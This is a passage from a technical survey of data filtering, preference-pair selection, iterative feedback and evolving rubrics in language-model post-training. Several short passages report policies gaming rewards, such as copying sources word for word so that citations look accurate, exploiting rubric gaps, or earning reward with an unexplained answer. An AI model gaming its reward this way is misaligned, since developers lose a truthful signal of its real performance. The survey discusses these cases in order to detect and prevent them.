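This uncertainty is a good reason not to delete every prompt that the policy fails at first. Chakma and colleagues retested 218 prompts that had earned no reward in at least one training run, and the model solved 116 of them at least once in 128 attempts. Performance also improved during training on prompts that earlier research had labelled "unlearnable", at about a third of the rate for "learnable" ones.

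### Resampling during training

A filter applied before training goes out of date as the policy improves. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced dynamic sampling to deal with this. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the program discards any group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. It keeps drawing new prompts until it has a full batch of groups with mixed results.

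Adding dynamic sampling raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of five changes to GRPO. But it was the last of the five to be added, so the gain may depend on the other four.

The method requires extra rollouts. If a share $w$ of the groups is wasted, filling a batch takes $1/(1-w)$ times as many groups. This is 1.8 times as many when 44% are wasted, and more than eight times as many when 88% are wasted, as in the collection above. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns about this extra computation. The *DAPO* developers say that a few very long answers often take up most of the generation time anyway, and that their model reached the same score sooner with dynamic sampling. Filtering out the clearly useless prompts first would reduce the number of extra rollouts.

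Using past pass rates takes less compute than generating fresh rollouts, but it is less reliable. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) first selects prompts by their past pass rates and then checks them against the current policy. Most of the prompts that failed this check were relatively easy.

### Medium or hard problems?

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, compared different tenths of the GSM8K training problems. Training on the hardest tenth raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 34.2 points, compared with 29.5 for a random tenth, 26.7 for problems of medium difficulty and 3.5 for the easiest. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports almost the opposite for two Qwen2.5-Math models, which gained most from medium problems and least from hard ones. They also gained more from easy and medium problems together than from the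 full set.

The two papers define "hard" differently. In the second, the starting model failed all eight attempts at every hard problem, so GRPO had little to learn from. Pikus and colleagues took the problems with the lowest pass rates, regardless of how low those rates were, and the model could still solve many of them. For Qwen3-4B, the hardest tenth produced groups with both correct and incorrect answers in 34% of training steps, compared with 4% for the easiest tenth. Many of the problems Pikus and colleagues call hard would count as medium in the other paper.

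The size of their gains also calls for some caution. In a related experiment, Qwen3-4B reached 84% on GSM8K after training, so a gain of 34 points suggests it started at around 50%. That is low for this model on grade-school maths, so some of the gain may have come from learning the expected answer format. They also report that only the hardest tenth of examples improved results on a harder competition, but that test had 15 questions and the improvement was one question.

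*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* comes closer to measuring $U$ directly, by training a model on one problem at a time, with ten problems from each level of difficulty. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some hard ones helped, but many did harm, occasionally leaving the model worse than before training. In one case, the model answered a geometry question with just "40", which was correct, and earned the reward without any reasoning. GRPO gives such rare successes a very large advantage.

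#### Solving problems more reliably or solving new ones

The best range also depends on what the developer wants to improve. The chance of solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Raising $p$, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from 90% to 99% on one problem improves single-attempt accuracy as much as raising it from 1% to 10% on another. With 16 attempts, the first change makes almost no difference to the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, while the second raises that chance from 15% to 81%.

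In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied a small image classifier that had seen some handwritten digits far more often than others. Further training with GRPO on the common digits reduced pass@$k$. Training on the rare digits increased it at first, then reduced it as the classifier forgot the common ones. They report the same pattern in language models, where training on hard problems does the most to expand the range of problems a model can solve, but long training on them causes forgetting.

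This is a reason to keep some easy problems. *DARE* keeps them by sampling prompts with pass rates near 50% more often, instead of excluding the rest. One of its possible settings weights prompts in proportion to $p(1-p)$, so a prompt with a 10% pass rate appears about a third as often as one with a 50% pass rate.

### Asking a second judge about preference pairs

Preference pairs have no pass rate, so the simplest filter is to have a second judge check whether the chosen answer is better. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) did this for five public DPO datasets, using a reward model as the second judge. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 data, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 20% to 30% of pairs. The share was lower in the fifth, which contains only code.

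When a second judge disagrees with a pair's original label, the label isn't necessarily wrong. Suppose 90% of the labels are right, the second judge is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The judge will then disagree with the labels on 22% of pairs. Removing those pairs cuts the share of wrong labels from 10% to 2%, but 61% of the removed pairs were labelled correctly.

If the judge makes all the same mistakes as the original labeller, plus a few of its own, the filter removes only correctly labelled pairs, and the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 10.5%. It is less clear how much judges' mistakes overlap in practice. Mahmoud and colleagues' two rubric graders made nearly the same mix of errors, which at least suggests common weaknesses.

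#### A strict filter that removed too much

Djuhera and colleagues then built their own dataset from all five. They used a language model to rate the prompts, and kept pairs with a good prompt and a chosen answer that the reward model scored highly and above the rejected one. They also removed duplicates. They trained eight models on the result, and the table shows two of these models' average scores on 14 benchmarks.

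| Training data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 pairs | about 271,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| Strict filter | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| More maths and code added | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| More information-seeking and reasoning prompts added | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The strict filter raised scores slightly on average but lowered them for coding and instruction following. It reduced the share of information-seeking prompts from 48.6% to 28.5%, although the paper also gives the original share as 38%. Adding the last 3,000 pairs, which included prompts of only average quality, improved all eight models. A filter that evaluates each example separately can't detect when it is removing too much of one kind of task.

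Two smaller models, with 3 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, did slightly worse with the strict filter than with the unfiltered Tülu 3 pairs. The final dataset combines five sources, so some of its advantage may come from the mixture rather than the filtering.

### Choosing the score difference

A developer can also select pairs by how far apart the two answers' scores are. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, tested this and several other choices separately, using an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 project. Llama-3.1-70B scored answers from 0 to 9. Training on pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 gave an average result 1.3 points better than training on pairs that differed by 1, and 5.4 points better than training on pairs that differed by 4 or more. The quality of the chosen answer mattered more. When score differences were similar, training on pairs whose chosen answer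 scored at least 8 gave a result 9.4 points better than training on pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less.

They then combined their best choices one at a time, using 14,000 pairs at every step:

| Change to the data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.0 |
| Ordinary pairs, which the judge compares directly | 40.4 |
| The judge scores each answer separately | 42.2 |
| Moderate score difference | 42.6 |
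| High-scoring answers | 44.0 |
| One answer from the policy and one from another model | 44.6 |
| Prompts on which different models get similar scores | 45.7 |

Selecting for a moderate gap in ordinary data raised the score by less than half a point. Avoiding very wide or very narrow gaps is sensible, but it didn't produce most of the improvement.

The last step in *AIR* keeps prompts whose scores vary little between different models' answers. Usually none of the models fails badly on such a prompt, so the pairs contrast good answers with slightly less good ones. RLVR needs prompts with mixed results instead, because its rewards of 0 or 1 can't record such small differences. Selecting prompts for low variance also gave results 2.2 points better than keeping those that language models had rated as high quality.

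High-scoring answers can still be bad training data for a particular model. When He and colleagues trained a model on pairs where either it or another model could supply the chosen answer, it averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks. The average was 15.9 when every chosen answer came from the other model and every rejected one from the model being trained, and 23.4 when the roles were reversed. They suggest that the model learned to recognise who wrote an answer, and that training on pairs where its own answers were always rejected pushed it away from its own way of writing.

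#### When the judges disagree

Choosing between two good answers to an open-ended prompt is often mainly a matter of taste. In *From Individual to Common*, Yin and Shi (2026) had GPT-4o write two answers to each of 10,000 such prompts. Three judges agreed with a leading reward model on only 53% to 63% of the pairs. Agreement is typically 80% to 90% when one answer is clearly better.

A small Gemma model averaged 55.9% on two chat benchmarks after training on the 6,000 pairs where two reward models agreed. Training on all 10,000 pairs gave 56.4% with one reward model's labels and 54.7% with the other's. Keeping only the agreed pairs therefore cut the data by 40% without clearly improving the result. Even random labels raised the score from 42.6% to 46.4%, so some of the gain did not come from the reward models' preferences.

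The contested pairs added little to these scores, but a developer who drops them also loses the evidence of differences in taste.

#### Selecting pairs for a particular model

The filters described so far mostly ignore what the policy already does. In *DEFT*, Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) count how much more often each token appears in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and multiply this difference by the log-probability that the model gives the token. They sum these products for each pair and keep the 5% of pairs with the lowest totals, where the model seems least inclined to write in the preferred way.

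On one version of a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, this method raised the score from a separate reward model from 57.7 to 61.6, compared with DPO on all the data. On another version, the overall score rose from 70.6 to 72.7, but harmlessness fell from 74.2 to 71.5. Zhu and colleagues also added their measure to the training loss, so the selection may not account for all of the improvement. Word counts are also a crude guide to reasoning, since "47" and "53" are equally ordinary tokens even when only one is the correct answer.

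### When a thousand examples are enough

Two projects from early 2025 suggested that a very small dataset can teach a model to reason. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 worked solutions, and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used about 800. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and reported large gains on competition maths.

The small number of examples in *s1* is slightly misleading, because the paper selected its 1,000 problems from 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on all 59,000 helped little more, but a random 1,000 did much worse, so the large collection was still needed to find the good examples. The model had also already been trained on a lot of mathematics. *LIMO* argues that a few good solutions mainly show a model how to use knowledge it already has, and the same examples helped an older Qwen model far less.

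Later evidence from reinforcement learning also points to the importance of earlier training. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen did nearly as well in maths and science when trained on eight problems as on 2,048, but Llama did not. Qwen2.5 had earlier been trained on 18 trillion tokens and Llama 3.2 on 9 trillion, and the maths version of Qwen was trained on another trillion tokens of mathematical text.

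A small dataset reduces the work of writing and checking problems, but not necessarily the amount of computation. Rahman and colleagues repeated eight problems to fill batches of 64, so training used more than 19,000 groups of rollouts in the 302 steps before the maths model's reward levelled off. Neither *s1* nor *LIMO* is good evidence that a thousand examples are enough for a subject the model barely knows.

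### Making use of the problems a filter discards

Filtering can only select from the problems a developer already has, and it tends to remove those that would show what the model can't yet do. Lu and colleagues tested whether such problems are still useful. They took 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed in all eight attempts and had a stronger model write a simpler version of each that needed some of the same steps. When given the simpler problem and its solution as an example, gpt-oss-120b solved 78 of the 98 at least once.

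One method breaks hard problems into smaller ones, writes new versions of those and combines them into new problems of suitable difficulty. In a controlled test, training on these problems gave an average score of 69.2 on four maths benchmarks, compared with 65.3 for the original problems and 63.9 for simple variations of them. The method uses several strong models to solve and check the problems, so it takes much more compute than a filter.

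### A sensible order for the filters

Nobody has tested a complete sequence against the alternatives, but the evidence supports this order:

1. Remove test questions and duplicates. A program can find most of them by looking for long runs of shared words, though it will miss paraphrases. Leaked test questions would make every later comparison unreliable, and a prompt that appears five times has five times the influence.
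2. Check the labels, starting with prompts where most rollouts agree on an answer other than the stored one. This has to come before the difficulty filter, because a wrong answer key can look ideal. If the key for the counting problem says 53 and the policy answers 53 half the time, the prompt has a pass rate of 50%.
3. For RLVR, measure pass rates with the current policy and the length limit that training will use. Drop the prompts it always solves, and set aside the ones it never solves for a later check. For preference pairs, favour strong chosen answers and avoid extreme score differences. Where a second judge disagrees, have a person check a sample before deleting the rest.
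4. Compare the mix of tasks before and after filtering, and put back examples of any kind that has become rare, even if their scores are only average.
5. During reinforcement learning, skip groups with identical rewards, and keep testing the policy on easy problems to catch forgetting.
6. Train a second model on a random subset of the same size. If it does as well, the improvement came from using less data or training for fewer steps, and the filters weren't worth their cost.

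## Why fixed datasets give way to repeated feedback

Filtering fits a dataset to one policy, and training then changes the policy. Prompts become too easy, and a reward model that could grade the old answers may grade the new ones poorly. Developers can respond by collecting new answers, new judgements or both during training.

### Offline, iterative and online feedback

The usual arrangements differ in who writes the answers and when the judging happens.

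| Feedback | Who writes the answers | When the judging happens |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | People or any models | Once, before training |
| Iterative | The policy, as it stands at the start of each round | Between rounds |
| Online | The policy, as it stands now | At every training step |

DPO on stored pairs is offline, and GRPO is online. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this distinction from whether data is on-policy, which depends only on where the answers came from. If a policy generates 10,000 answers and people compare them before training starts, the feedback is offline, but the data is on-policy at the first update. The data becomes less on-policy with each update after that.

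New answers don't always require new human judgements. In RLVR, the model generates new rollouts at every step, but the answer key stays the same. Iterative DPO often uses one reward model, trained before the first round, to label the answers in all later rounds.

Developers of chat models first used human feedback in repeated rounds of data collection and training. In 2022, Anthropic reported updating its reward models and policies about once a week with new human comparisons. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta also collected human comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model as the batches arrived.

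In three recent open-model projects, by contrast, programs and models do the repeated judging, and people mostly write prompts, tests and rubrics. Olmo 3's developers kept the DPO pairs fixed and sampled fresh answers only in the reinforcement learning stage. Instella-MoE's developers (2026) reused Olmo 3's pairs, although their own model had written none of the answers. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long answers with citations. The model first imitated about 16,000 worked examples from GPT-5, then went through reinforcement learning, during which a language model revised the rubrics.

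### Good answers that the data leaves out

One argument for repetition is that a fixed dataset may not contain the answers the policy most needs to learn. Pan and colleagues prove a version of this for DPO. They treat each answer to a prompt as having its own adjustable log-ratio, $\ell(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. One training step changes it by

$$\Delta \ell(y) = \eta\,\beta\, n(y)\,\big[P_{\text{data}}(y \text{ wins}) - P_\theta(y \text{ wins})\big]$$

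where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $n(y)$ is how many times the answer appears per pair, on average. $P_{\text{data}}$ is how often it wins its comparisons, and $P_\theta$ is how often the policy's implicit scores predict that it will win. An answer becomes more likely if the policy underrates it and less likely if the policy overrates it. If it appears in no pair, $n(y)$ is 0 and nothing pushes it either way.

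Suppose every pair for the counting problem prefers 53 to 8. Before training, the two answers have equal implicit scores, so the policy gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. The first training step pushes 53 up and 8 down by the same amount, and does not push the correct answer, 47, in either direction.

The theorem is slightly too strong in stating that the missing answer's probability doesn't change at all, because its proof changes each log-ratio separately and ignores that probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the policy starts with 60% for 53 and 20% each for 8 and the missing answer, 47. If a step multiplies the weight of 53 by $e^{0.1}$ and that of 8 by $e^{-0.1}$, the probability of 47 falls to 19.2%. If 53 had started at 20% and 8 at 60%, the same step would have raised it to 20.7%. Neither change depends on 47 being correct, so Pan and colleagues' practical point still holds.

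A larger simplification is to give each answer its own parameter. In a real model, all answers share the same parameters, so training on some answers changes the probabilities of others. In an experiment by Geng and colleagues, the preferred answer in each pair had three bold headings and the rejected answer had two, but the trained model wrote 81. The policy had therefore moved far towards answers that appeared in none of the pairs.

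That experiment is also a good argument for collecting feedback repeatedly. A second round of comparisons would have included answers with dozens of headings, and anyone comparing them would have marked them down. This could not happen with the original pairs because they contained no such answers.

Repeated sampling can fill gaps only with answers the policy can already write. If the policy gives the correct answer, 47, in 2% of attempts, eight samples have a 15% chance of including it at least once. Once training has raised that share to 10%, the chance is 57%, so early successes make later ones easier to find. If the policy never gives 47, more rounds are unlikely to help, and the answer has to come from a person or another model. Zhao and colleagues similarly distinguish outside answers, which can introduce behaviour the policy wouldn't reliably produce, from the policy's own rollouts,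 which correct what it actually does. Poor coverage is therefore a reason to collect more varied answers, whether from the policy or from other sources.

### A reward model that falls out of date

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, and training the policy moves its answers away from them. In the counting problem, a reward model that learned only to spot a missing subtraction is of little use once the policy always subtracts. Whether an answer is correct then depends on the counts, which the reward model never had to learn to check.

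If a reward model's accuracy on the policy's answers drops from 80% to 60%, the factor $1-2\alpha$ from the discussion of label noise drops from 0.6 to 0.2. The signal is then a third as strong, even though the reward model's accuracy on the old test pairs hasn't changed. Meta gave this kind of drift as its reason for collecting comparisons of the latest Llama 2 model's answers before each new round.

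Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, offer indirect evidence from programming. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 24,000 problems that had verified tests, and kept the programs it wrote during training. They then trained a reward model, CodeScaler, on pairs of these programs, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The table shows how policies scored on four coding benchmarks after training with different rewards.

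| Reward in training | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM, a reward model for code | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| The tests themselves | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.4 |

CodeScaler even outperformed the tests that had labelled its data. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its finer scores. For example, a reward model can still rank a group of programs that all fail the tests.

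Drift alone doesn't explain the gap between CodeScaler and Skywork-Reward-V2. Part of the gap comes from a check that rejects broken code before scoring, since adding this check raised the Skywork result from 29.3 to about 32.0. Label quality also matters. The CodeScaler team trained a second reward model on programs from the same policy, but used problems with machine-written tests instead of verified ones. The policy trained with this second reward model scored 11.6 on Codeforces problems, compared with 16.0 for the policy trained with the first.

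Two other details weaken a strict version of the drift argument. The 14-billion-parameter policy gained more from CodeScaler than the 8-billion one did, even though CodeScaler learned from programs written by the smaller model. The team trained CodeScaler only once, and it remained stable throughout the run. Learning from a wide range of realistic attempts, from early failures to late successes, may matter more than having the latest answers.

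Skywork-Reward-V2 failed outright in a longer run on 44,000 problems, where answers became extremely long and reward scores fell rapidly. A policy that exploits a reward model normally gets rising scores, so something other than exploitation may have caused this collapse.

### Prompts that stop teaching

The simplest reason to collect more data is that the model learns to solve the existing prompts. If training raises the pass rate on a set of prompts from 50% to 95%, about two thirds of the groups of eight rollouts no longer provide a training signal because all eight are correct. DPO similarly gives less weight to preference pairs as the policy learns to separate them.

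When prompts have answer keys, this is the easiest kind of ageing to fix, because the developer needs harder prompts with keys but nobody has to judge the new rollouts by hand. A large stock of unused problems can last many rounds if the developer keeps measuring pass rates.

New feedback is more expensive to collect for tasks without an answer key, because people have to judge the new answers and each judgement takes longer as the policy improves.

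### One round from start to finish

The following hypothetical round trains a policy to write explanations, such as one that tells a twelve-year-old why we subtract 6 in the counting problem.

1. **Sample.** The current policy writes eight answers to each of 3,000 prompts, or 24,000 in all.
2. **Select.** A program picks 2,000 pairs for people to compare. It takes 1,600 where two reward models disagree or where the answers look unlike those from earlier rounds, and 400 at random.
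3. **Judge.** Annotators compare the answers without seeing any scores. At a quarter of an hour per pair and $50 an hour, this costs $25,000.
4. **Retrain the reward model.** It learns from the 1,600 selected pairs and all the earlier ones. Without the earlier pairs it might forget that an answer of 8 is worse than one of 53. The developer then checks it on the 400 random pairs. The selected pairs would be a poor test because they are unusually difficult.
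5. **Train the policy.** The reward model scores all 24,000 answers, and the best and worst answers to each prompt become a DPO pair. The developer could instead use reinforcement learning, with the reward model scoring fresh rollouts.
6. **Test the result.** Annotators compare the new policy's answers with the old one's on prompts that training never used. They also compare pairs of the new policy's answers, to find out whether the reward model still agrees with people.

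With 400 test pairs, the estimate of the reward model's accuracy is uncertain by about 4 or 5 points either way. That many pairs is enough to detect a fall from 80% to 60%, but a fall of 3 points could be chance.

Many projects skip the human comparisons after the first round. This saves the $25,000, but nothing then corrects the reward model if it has started to give the wrong answers higher scores.

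### How much repeated sampling adds

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) provides the clearest direct comparison. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small, old model, on chat prompts from HH-RLHF. A larger "gold" reward model, instead of people, relabelled the original pairs and later judged the results.

Offline DPO used those pairs directly. For iterative DPO, the researchers first trained a preference model on the same pairs. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote eight answers per prompt for a third of the prompts, and the preference model picked the best and worst answer to each. The gold model gave no further labels, so the test separates the effect of repeated sampling from the effect of further gold labels.

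The researchers then flipped some of the original labels at random and reran everything. The figures are win rates, averaged over comparisons with the starting model's answers and with the dataset's chosen answers. DP3O is their own offline method.

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | Iterative, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | DP3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 41.2% | 61.8% | 72.7% | 68.0% |
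| 30% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 44.2% | 54.4% | 59.6% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 11.3% | 39.9% |

With clean labels, three rounds of feedback beat offline DPO by 9.4 points but took 2.67 hours instead of 0.92. The advantage appeared only in the last round, partly because each round used a third of the prompts.

Since both methods started from the same labels, the extra rounds could not add information about what the gold model preferred. Zhang and colleagues trace much of the gain to the separate preference model, which ranked new answers more accurately than the DPO policy's implicit scores did. It was also less prone to memorise wrong labels. When the researchers randomised the labels, DPO could fit all of them, while the preference model stayed at chance.

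DP3O tries to get this benefit without sampling any new answers. It trains the preference model, then uses its probabilities to soften the original labels. If the preference model gives the chosen answer a probability $\hat p$ of winning, the policy trains towards

$$(1-\alpha)\,\hat p + \alpha$$

instead of 1. Here $\alpha$ controls how far to trust the original label. With $\hat p = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is 0.85, so a close comparison no longer pushes the two answers as far apart.

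DP3O recovered about half of the iterative method's lead with clean labels. This supports the explanation, but the fresh answers may also have mattered. The gold model and the preference model had the same mathematical form, which may have made the preference model look better than it would against real people.

Some of offline DPO's shortfall may also come from its loss, so a better loss could close part of the gap without new data. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove under fairly mild assumptions that a policy trained with DPO or a similar loss can't improve where the starting model was poor without getting worse where it was already ideal. They accept that online methods often do better, but consider offline ones worth improving.

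The results provide little evidence about reasoning because the prompts were ordinary conversation. Zhang and colleagues also tested their offline methods on GSM8K after training Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. Accuracy fell from 46.3% to 38.7% with DPO and to 43.3% with DP3O, but they report no iterative result for comparison.

#### When the judge's mistakes come back

In the run with 45% flipped labels, repetition made the iterative policy much worse. By the third round, it won only 17% of comparisons with its starting point. A preference model that had learned nothing would have picked pairs at random, which should have left the policy roughly unchanged. The steep decline suggests that the preference model had learned some preferences backwards.

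Choosing the best and worst of eight answers makes such errors more damaging, because it selects the answers where a mistaken preference has the greatest effect. The next policy then generates more answers of the favoured kind. In offline DPO, the bad labels cause harm only once, and 55% of the labels are still correct.

When 30% of the labels were flipped, by contrast, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO by 5 points. The danger of adding rounds therefore depends on how much the preference model can learn from its labels, so a developer should check that first.

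### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric can also stop distinguishing better answers from worse ones as the policy improves. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks, so the rubric can't separate them, even though one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid.

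Their method adds criteria before each policy update:

1. The current policy and an older version each write eight answers to the prompt.
2. A language model compares the answers in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns the useful differences into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight.
4. The grader scores the policy's answers on the original criteria and the new ones together.

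When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with human-written rubrics, revising the rubrics during training improved results by up to 8% over leaving them fixed. The rubrics averaged 10 criteria for general prompts and 18 for science and mathematics. The 8% gain was the largest across several tests, so the typical gain was smaller.

They also give a mathematical reason to add missing criteria. If $g_U$ is the update that a complete rubric would produce and $g_R$ the update from the current one, then

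$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le C \sum_{j\ \text{missing}} |w_j|$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of a missing criterion and $C$ depends only on the policy. If criteria with weights of 1.0 and 0.7 are missing, adding the heavier one cuts the limit on the error from $1.7C$ to $0.7C$. The argument assumes that the new criterion belongs in the complete rubric. A mistaken criterion would add an error that the formula doesn't count.

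#### Dropping criteria that no longer separate answers

In DR Tulu, the model that writes new criteria is given the policy's answers and everything the policy found in its searches. It can therefore write criteria about facts that were not available to it when the rubric was first drawn up. It also writes negative criteria for tricks, such as the word-for-word copying from sources that some answers used to make their citations look accurate.

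Shao and colleagues keep the list short by removing added criteria on which every answer gets the same score. Such a criterion adds the same amount to every reward, so GRPO cancels it out. They rank the rest by how much their scores vary and keep the top ones.

This is a sensible way to remove exhausted criteria, but it could keep a vague criterion over a clear one that most answers meet, because scores also vary widely when the grader marks almost at random. Removing a criterion also removes the penalty if the policy later stops meeting it. DR Tulu guards against this by keeping the initial criteria throughout training.

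The model's average score on four tests of long research answers rose from 53.9 after the imitation stage to 65.6 after reinforcement learning. The baseline had no reinforcement learning at all, so the gain doesn't show how much the changing rubrics contributed. The reinforcement learning took 27,000 GPU hours, compared with 136 for the imitation stage.

#### Faults that nobody has seen yet

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, object that rubrics of this kind adapt only to behaviour the policy has already produced. Their method, described earlier, looks for gaps before training by writing answers that pass the rubric despite a serious fault.

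One of their tests supports the objection. Revising rubrics with ordinary answers that passed them raised accuracy at picking the better of two answers by only 2.7 points, compared with 7 points for deliberately faulty answers. But the ordinary answers came from a model that wasn't rewarded for exploiting the rubric, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning is, and might expose more faults. Yang and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary and did not test them against each other.

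The delay may also be shorter than the objection implies. Rezaei and colleagues add criteria before the update, so a fault can be penalized in the same step it first appears. The language model has to detect the fault, however, and comparing answers may not reveal it if the older policy has it too. Comparing with the policy from before training should make a slowly growing fault easier to detect, although in Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, comparing with the policy's previous version worked about as well.

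Both methods can also turn a judge's mistakes into rubric criteria. If a language model wrongly labels a short medical answer as incomplete, the new criterion will reward padding in every later rollout for that prompt.

### When new rejected answers add little

Some developers keep a set of strong chosen answers and take only the rejected ones from the current policy. Pan and colleagues prove that this is close to ordinary imitation. The argument starts from the DPO update, which pushes the parameters in the direction

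$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_r) - \hat r(y_c)\big)\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_c) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_r)\big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit score from DPO, and $\nabla$ is the change in parameters that would make an answer more likely. When $\beta$ is small, the implicit scores are close together and $\sigma$ is close to one half. The rejected answers are random samples from the policy, so their average contribution is

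$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Only the push towards the chosen answers remains. It is the SFT update multiplied by $\beta/2$, along with a small pull towards the reference model.

The two methods gave similar results in the experiments. The last row shows DPO with the same chosen answers and fixed rejected answers of the lowest quality.

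| Training | AlpacaEval 2, Open Assistant data | AlpacaEval 2, UltraFeedback data | GSM8K, UltraFeedback data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen answers | 18.7 | 35.8 | 79.5 |
| DPO with fresh rejected answers | 19.0 | 37.6 | 79.7 |
| DPO with fixed rejected answers | 20.9 | 36.5 | 80.4 |

Sampling new rejected answers throughout training brought no consistent benefit here. This isn't evidence against iterative DPO in general, because its chosen answers also come from the policy and can improve with each round.

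Another test by Pan and colleagues seems to conflict with the theorem. Mixing in 10% of data whose rejected answers came from the policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further gain. The researchers selected the policy's answers by quality instead of sampling them at random, so the answers' contributions need not cancel out. With weaker chosen answers, the same 10% raised AlpacaEval 2 only from 25.8 to 27.7.

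### When a fixed dataset is enough

Repeated feedback makes results harder to reproduce. With a published set of preference pairs, anyone can compare two algorithms fairly by training both on the same data. When feedback is repeated, each round depends on what the previous policy wrote. DR Tulu's data and code are public, but a new run would get different search results, and the commercial models that wrote the grading criteria and applied them may no longer be available.

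A fixed set of pairs is reasonable for a short stage that brings in behaviour from other models, as in Olmo 3, particularly if training stops before the policy has moved far. It is also safer when the labels are too noisy to train a good reward model. In that case, the developer would do better to spend the money for a second round on correcting the first.

When mathematics and code problems have reliable answer keys, the same prompts and keys can be reused while the policy generates new rollouts. The developer has to replace prompts as they become easy, but repeated human labelling would add little.

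A small test can show whether another round of human feedback is worth paying for. The developer collects a few hundred human comparisons of the trained policy's answers and checks how often the reward model agrees with them. If it agrees about as often as it did on the earlier test pairs, it can probably label the next round alone. If agreement has dropped by more than chance would explain, new human judgements are worth buying, starting with the kinds of answer the reward model now misjudges.
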